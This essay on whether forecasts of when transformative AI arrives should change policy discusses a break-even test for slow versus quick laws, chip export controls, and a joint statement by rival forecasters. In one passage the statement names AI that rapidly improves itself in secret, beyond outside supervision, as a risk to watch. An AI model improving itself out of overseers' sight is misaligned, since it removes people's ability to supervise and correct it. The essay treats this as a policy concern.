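Lifland and Amodei both think dangerous AI may be close. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, while Amodei wants them to keep training models under supervision. They disagree mainly about how many years it would take to make AI safe, so agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive wouldn't resolve their dispute. Sarma and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a government official and a venture capitalist accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

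People who expect very different dates can also agree on what to do. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, guesses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most dramatic changes in perhaps 50 to 100 years. The project would start preparing now even if that were right. It argues that a late date would only leave the problem to our children, and compares AI to climate change and antibiotic resistance, where people now wish that earlier generations had acted.

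Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the size of the risk. The forecasters reply that estimates of the chance of nuclear war also vary widely. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%. That is a good reply to anyone who would ignore AI risk until the estimates converge, but it doesn't make the AI estimates more reliable.

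### A break-even test

Sometimes the date really is what divides people, and a short calculation can show when. Suppose a government has the staff and the votes for only one of two projects. One is a measure that takes a year. The other is a law that takes seven years and would do k times as much good once in force. If the yearly chance of the milestone is constant, the law is the better choice only when

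k > 2^(6/median)

The 6 is the number of extra years the law takes. As before, k must exceed about 2.8 if the median is 4 years and about 1.2 if it is 24 years.

| k | The law is better if the median is more than | Choice with a 4-year median | Choice with a 24-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 44 years away | Measure | Measure |
| 1.5 | 10 years away | Measure | Law |
| 2 | 6 years away | Measure | Law |
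| 2.5 | 4.5 years away | Measure | Law |
| 4 | 3 years away | Law | Law |

The two forecasters choose differently only when k is between 1.2 and 2.8. Outside that range, the government would waste money by paying someone to find out which of them was right.

Even within the range, knowing which forecaster is right has limited value. Suppose k is 2 and the government thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. It should choose the law, which is worth 1.11 on average, over the measure, which is worth 0.91. If it could first find out who was right, it would switch to the measure if that was the 4-year forecaster, and the average would rise to 1.24. The information is therefore worth about 0.12, or an eighth of the measure's value if it were certain to be in time. The information is worth the most, about 0.18, when k is 1.6.

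Nobody can forecast the exact year, but a forecast that precise would be useful more often. A government that knew AI was three years away would choose the measure even if the law would do five times as much good.

The range also shrinks if late policies keep some of their value. If both projects are worth half as much when they come too late, the forecasters disagree only when k is between about 1.1 and 1.4. Governments can often do both projects, in which case they don't have to choose.

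Estimating k is usually much harder than finding a forecast. Nobody has measured how much more good a licensing law would do than a disclosure law, and informed people could easily differ by a factor of ten. Moving the median forecast from 4 years to 24 changes the break-even point by a factor of only 2.4. So people who disagree about a bill will often make more progress by discussing what it would achieve than when AI will arrive.

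### Chip export controls

The test assumes that a policy does some good no matter when transformative AI arrives, which may not be true of US export controls on advanced chips. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the controls could keep China behind when it matters most. If it arrives much later, they may have given China the time and motive to build a chip industry that the United States can't restrict.

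The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) treats when transformative AI will arrive as the central question in the debate over these controls. It thinks the controls could give America and its allies a strategic advantage if transformative AI is two or three years away, but it wants the controls to be flexible because the date is uncertain. The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks American officials probably assumed that AGI was near. In *America's plan to control global AI*, he cites an unnamed official who put the lead over China at 6 to 18 months and said that "every minute counts".

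Others expect superintelligence later and reach the opposite conclusion. In December 2025, President Trump said his administration would approve sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* defends the decision, arguing that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

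Suppose the controls help America until about 2035 and hurt it after that. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives roughly a 70% chance that the milestone comes while the controls still help, and Ord's gives less than 50%. If the help and the harm were equally large, Kokotajlo should support the controls and Ord should oppose them.

Recent events support the first half of this story. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requires data centres abroad to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies got 24% of their AI computing power by renting it abroad and another 22% from smuggled chips. Two days after the rule was announced, the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies,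 said a future model could take longer to develop. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, dropped a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says Chinese developers had been only about six months behind American ones and predicts that the next year will be especially painful for them.

The evidence that the controls will backfire is weaker. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* reports that Chinese companies now treat home-grown chips as a priority rather than a back-up plan. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that shares in China's chip suppliers rose sharply after the rule. But share prices reflect how well investors expect the chips to sell and don't measure their quality. CXMT, a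 Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable.

China also seems determined to build its own chips whatever the United States does. After the United States approved exports of the H200 to China, China in effect blocked them so that companies would buy Chinese chips instead. Selling China more chips may therefore do little to slow its chip industry, which would remove much of the argument for loosening the controls if AI is far off.

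Some analysts favour tight controls for long-term reasons. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, warns that the Trump administration may be giving up lasting technological advantage for a short period of good relations. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that, on current trends, training a single leading model by 2030 will take millions of chips, which China could find harder to match than today's requirements. CSIS also warns against planning only for the short term when the arrival date of advanced AI is unknown.

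The type of export control matters too. Limits on finished chips affect Chinese models within a year or two. Limits on chipmaking machines take longer, perhaps five years, but they make it harder for China to replace the chips it can't buy. Someone who expects advanced AI in the 2040s could reasonably oppose the first kind and support the second.

The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argued that chip policy would come too late if AI was near and wouldn't decide the outcome if AI was far off. After others objected, the writer added a note accepting that export controls probably would matter.

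Whether chip controls help or harm could depend on when advanced AI arrives, but only if the controls are a major reason China is building its own chip industry, and the H200 episode suggests they aren't. Frequent policy changes do harm whenever it arrives. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the contradictory policies of the White House and Congress have left America's supply-chain partners unable to plan.

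### The joint statement

The best-known opponents in the argument over how fast AI will change the world are Narayanan and Kapoor on one side and the *AI 2027* forecasters on the other. In July 2025, Kapoor attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which he and five others from the two sides rewrote until they all accepted it. *Asterisk* published it in November 2025.

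They agreed on several policies:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their systems during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and independent researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should build enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- AI systems shouldn't have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
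- Governments should watch for AI that rapidly improves itself in secret.

They supported the last of these for different reasons. The forecasters think AI that automates AI research could improve explosively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent that. But they all think that if it happened in secret, nobody outside the company could supervise it or coordinate a response.

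The statement does not propose a pause, a licensing system or a limit on how capable a company may make its models. The two sides still disagree about what would keep very advanced AI safe. The forecasters think companies must learn to give AI the right aims, because other controls will fail once it is much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other controls more. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

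In their earlier essay, the forecasters called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The two sides' disagreements include the most restrictive policies, such as the pause Lifland wants. Kapoor and Narayanan would count a pause as an extraordinary intervention that needs much stronger evidence.

The five's agreement on policies outlasted their agreement on the forecast. All five had agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, would probably not arrive before 2029, though the three forecasters agreed "only barely". In November 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates much earlier, so they could hardly endorse that forecast now. Narayanan and Kapoor had given no date to revise, and in May 2026 they were still arguing for resilience instead of restrictions.

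But none of the listed policies depended on that sentence. California had enacted versions of some of them before the statement appeared, and New York and Illinois have done so since. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement at a more general level in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They say people need to keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that rival powers need enough stability to make this possible. Both goals seem sensible under almost any forecast, but they are too broad to settle an argument about a bill.

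### Do dates matter much?

In 2022, while working at OpenAI, Brundage argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* that people spent too much effort on timelines, because most of the actions they should take were the same under any reasonable forecast. Companies needed better ways to assess risk, he wrote, governments needed capable staff, and someone had to get serious regulation started. He accepted that it would matter whether AGI was 1 year away or 100. He later wrote that time was up for AI policy.

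He and his colleagues had correctly expected AI to get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but he said this didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to study the risks of each system once it existed, work with other organisations, and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts. He said he would reconsider if someone showed him realistic cases where plausible differences in timelines led to substantially different policies. Chip controls may be such a case.

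Commenters pointed out that slow work loses value when AI is near. One gave the example of a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect, which is worth less than half as much if the median is 20 years away. Another said that the difference between 5 and 10 years mattered a great deal to his choice of research, but the difference between 20 and 25 mattered much less. The same is true of laws under the constant-chance formula. Moving the median from 5 years to 10 raises a seven-year law's chance of being in time from 38% to 62%, while moving it from 20 to 25 raises it only from 78% to 82%.

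Some campaigners for an immediate pause want companies to stop whether advanced AI is 3 years away or 15, so a new forecast doesn't change their demand. They complain that people give up promising projects that would have their greatest effect in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. That would be a mistake, since a project can do good before its effect peaks, and AI may arrive later than the median forecast.

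Dates still affect how and when advocates of a pause should campaign. If the important decisions will come before January 2029, they need to persuade the Trump administration. If the decisions will come in the 2030s, it makes more sense to train people and save money. Asking for a pause too early might make politicians less willing to listen when AI is more dangerous, or it might make the idea familiar, so that politicians turn to it after an accident.

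Brundage partly changed his mind in 2024. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* still described many useful policies as fairly independent of the exact date. But he had come to think that most policymakers wouldn't act unless they saw the situation as urgent, so someone had to explain credibly why it was urgent.

His original view holds up well for the policies in the joint statement, but less well for choices about which of them to do first, how much to spend, and whether to add restrictions that would be hard to justify if AI were decades away.

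### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. Some are worth having on any forecast: technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and places for countries to coordinate. This is close to Clark's list of "no regret" actions. Other policies make sense only on some forecasts. For example, officials who impose strict safety requirements soon are assuming that AI is close, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to say openly which assumption they are making and to revisit it as evidence comes in.

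One proposal is to give research, training and computing infrastructure steady support whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting wastes money. Under the same proposal, security planning would use the earlier of the plausible dates.

Forecasters who support the same policies can still disagree about which should come first, depending on when they expect AI to arrive. Sarma and colleagues accept that if the leaders of some AI companies are right about the dates, much of this preparation won't be ready in time, and they advise starting with what governments can do quickly. A government that expects AI in 2028 might borrow experts from companies and universities this winter, while one that expects it in 2045 could set up a graduate programme.

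They go too far when they say that whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2030 has "limited operational consequence". The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, and the last of the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect in August 2028. Both would come too late for AGI in 2027 but in time for AGI in 2030.

Their most useful advice is to ask how a policy would change the outcome, which a probability alone doesn't show. Lifland's estimate that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months is the kind of forecast they mean. A legislator can use that figure to decide whether the rule is worth the burden it imposes, even without a firm view on when automation will come.

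A vivid scenario can leave this question out. In Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted*, a researcher who studies AI's effects on society complains that *AI 2027* described events as if they were inevitable, so it gave her no idea where her own decisions fit in.

### Forecasts as persuasion

People also use forecasts to win support. Brundage wants evidence of urgency to persuade policymakers, and company leaders use near dates to attract investors. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the company leaders' use is harmful. He defines "deep hype" as promises to transform civilisation at some vague future time, which nobody can check now. He thinks investors and company leaders use these promises to keep funding coming, to make regulation look obsolete, and to present themselves as the right people to guide the technology.

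He bases this on statements and documents from people promoting AGI, who do have a financial interest in being believed, but that doesn't make their forecasts false. His criticism also applies better to vague promises than to forecasts that name a year and a test, such as those Lifland and Kokotajlo have published and then graded. Near dates aren't always used to argue against regulation either, since Amodei uses them to argue for a federal law. The complaint about checking is stronger against the November forecast, because Anthropic redacted the most important data behind it.

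A forecast that enough people believe can help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips were improving became a target for the industry. Companies expected to lose if they fell behind that pace, so they worked to keep up. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts can have similar effects. A near date can attract money and talent that speed up development, and it can also prompt regulation that slows it down. People who publicise a near date to get a law passed can't control which of these effects it has.

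People who name a year risk their reputation. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns that most people hear a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the prediction failed. He expected this to happen in 2027 because many people had heard of *AI 2027* and many news reports had presented it as a firm prediction.

The same forecasters have again put a large probability on 2027, but their own figures imply a 35–65% chance that the year will end without AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. If that happens, opponents of regulation would probably say the forecast was unreasonable, although the miss alone wouldn't show that. A law passed because of a date would then be harder to defend than one passed because of a past event, such as the Hugging Face attack.
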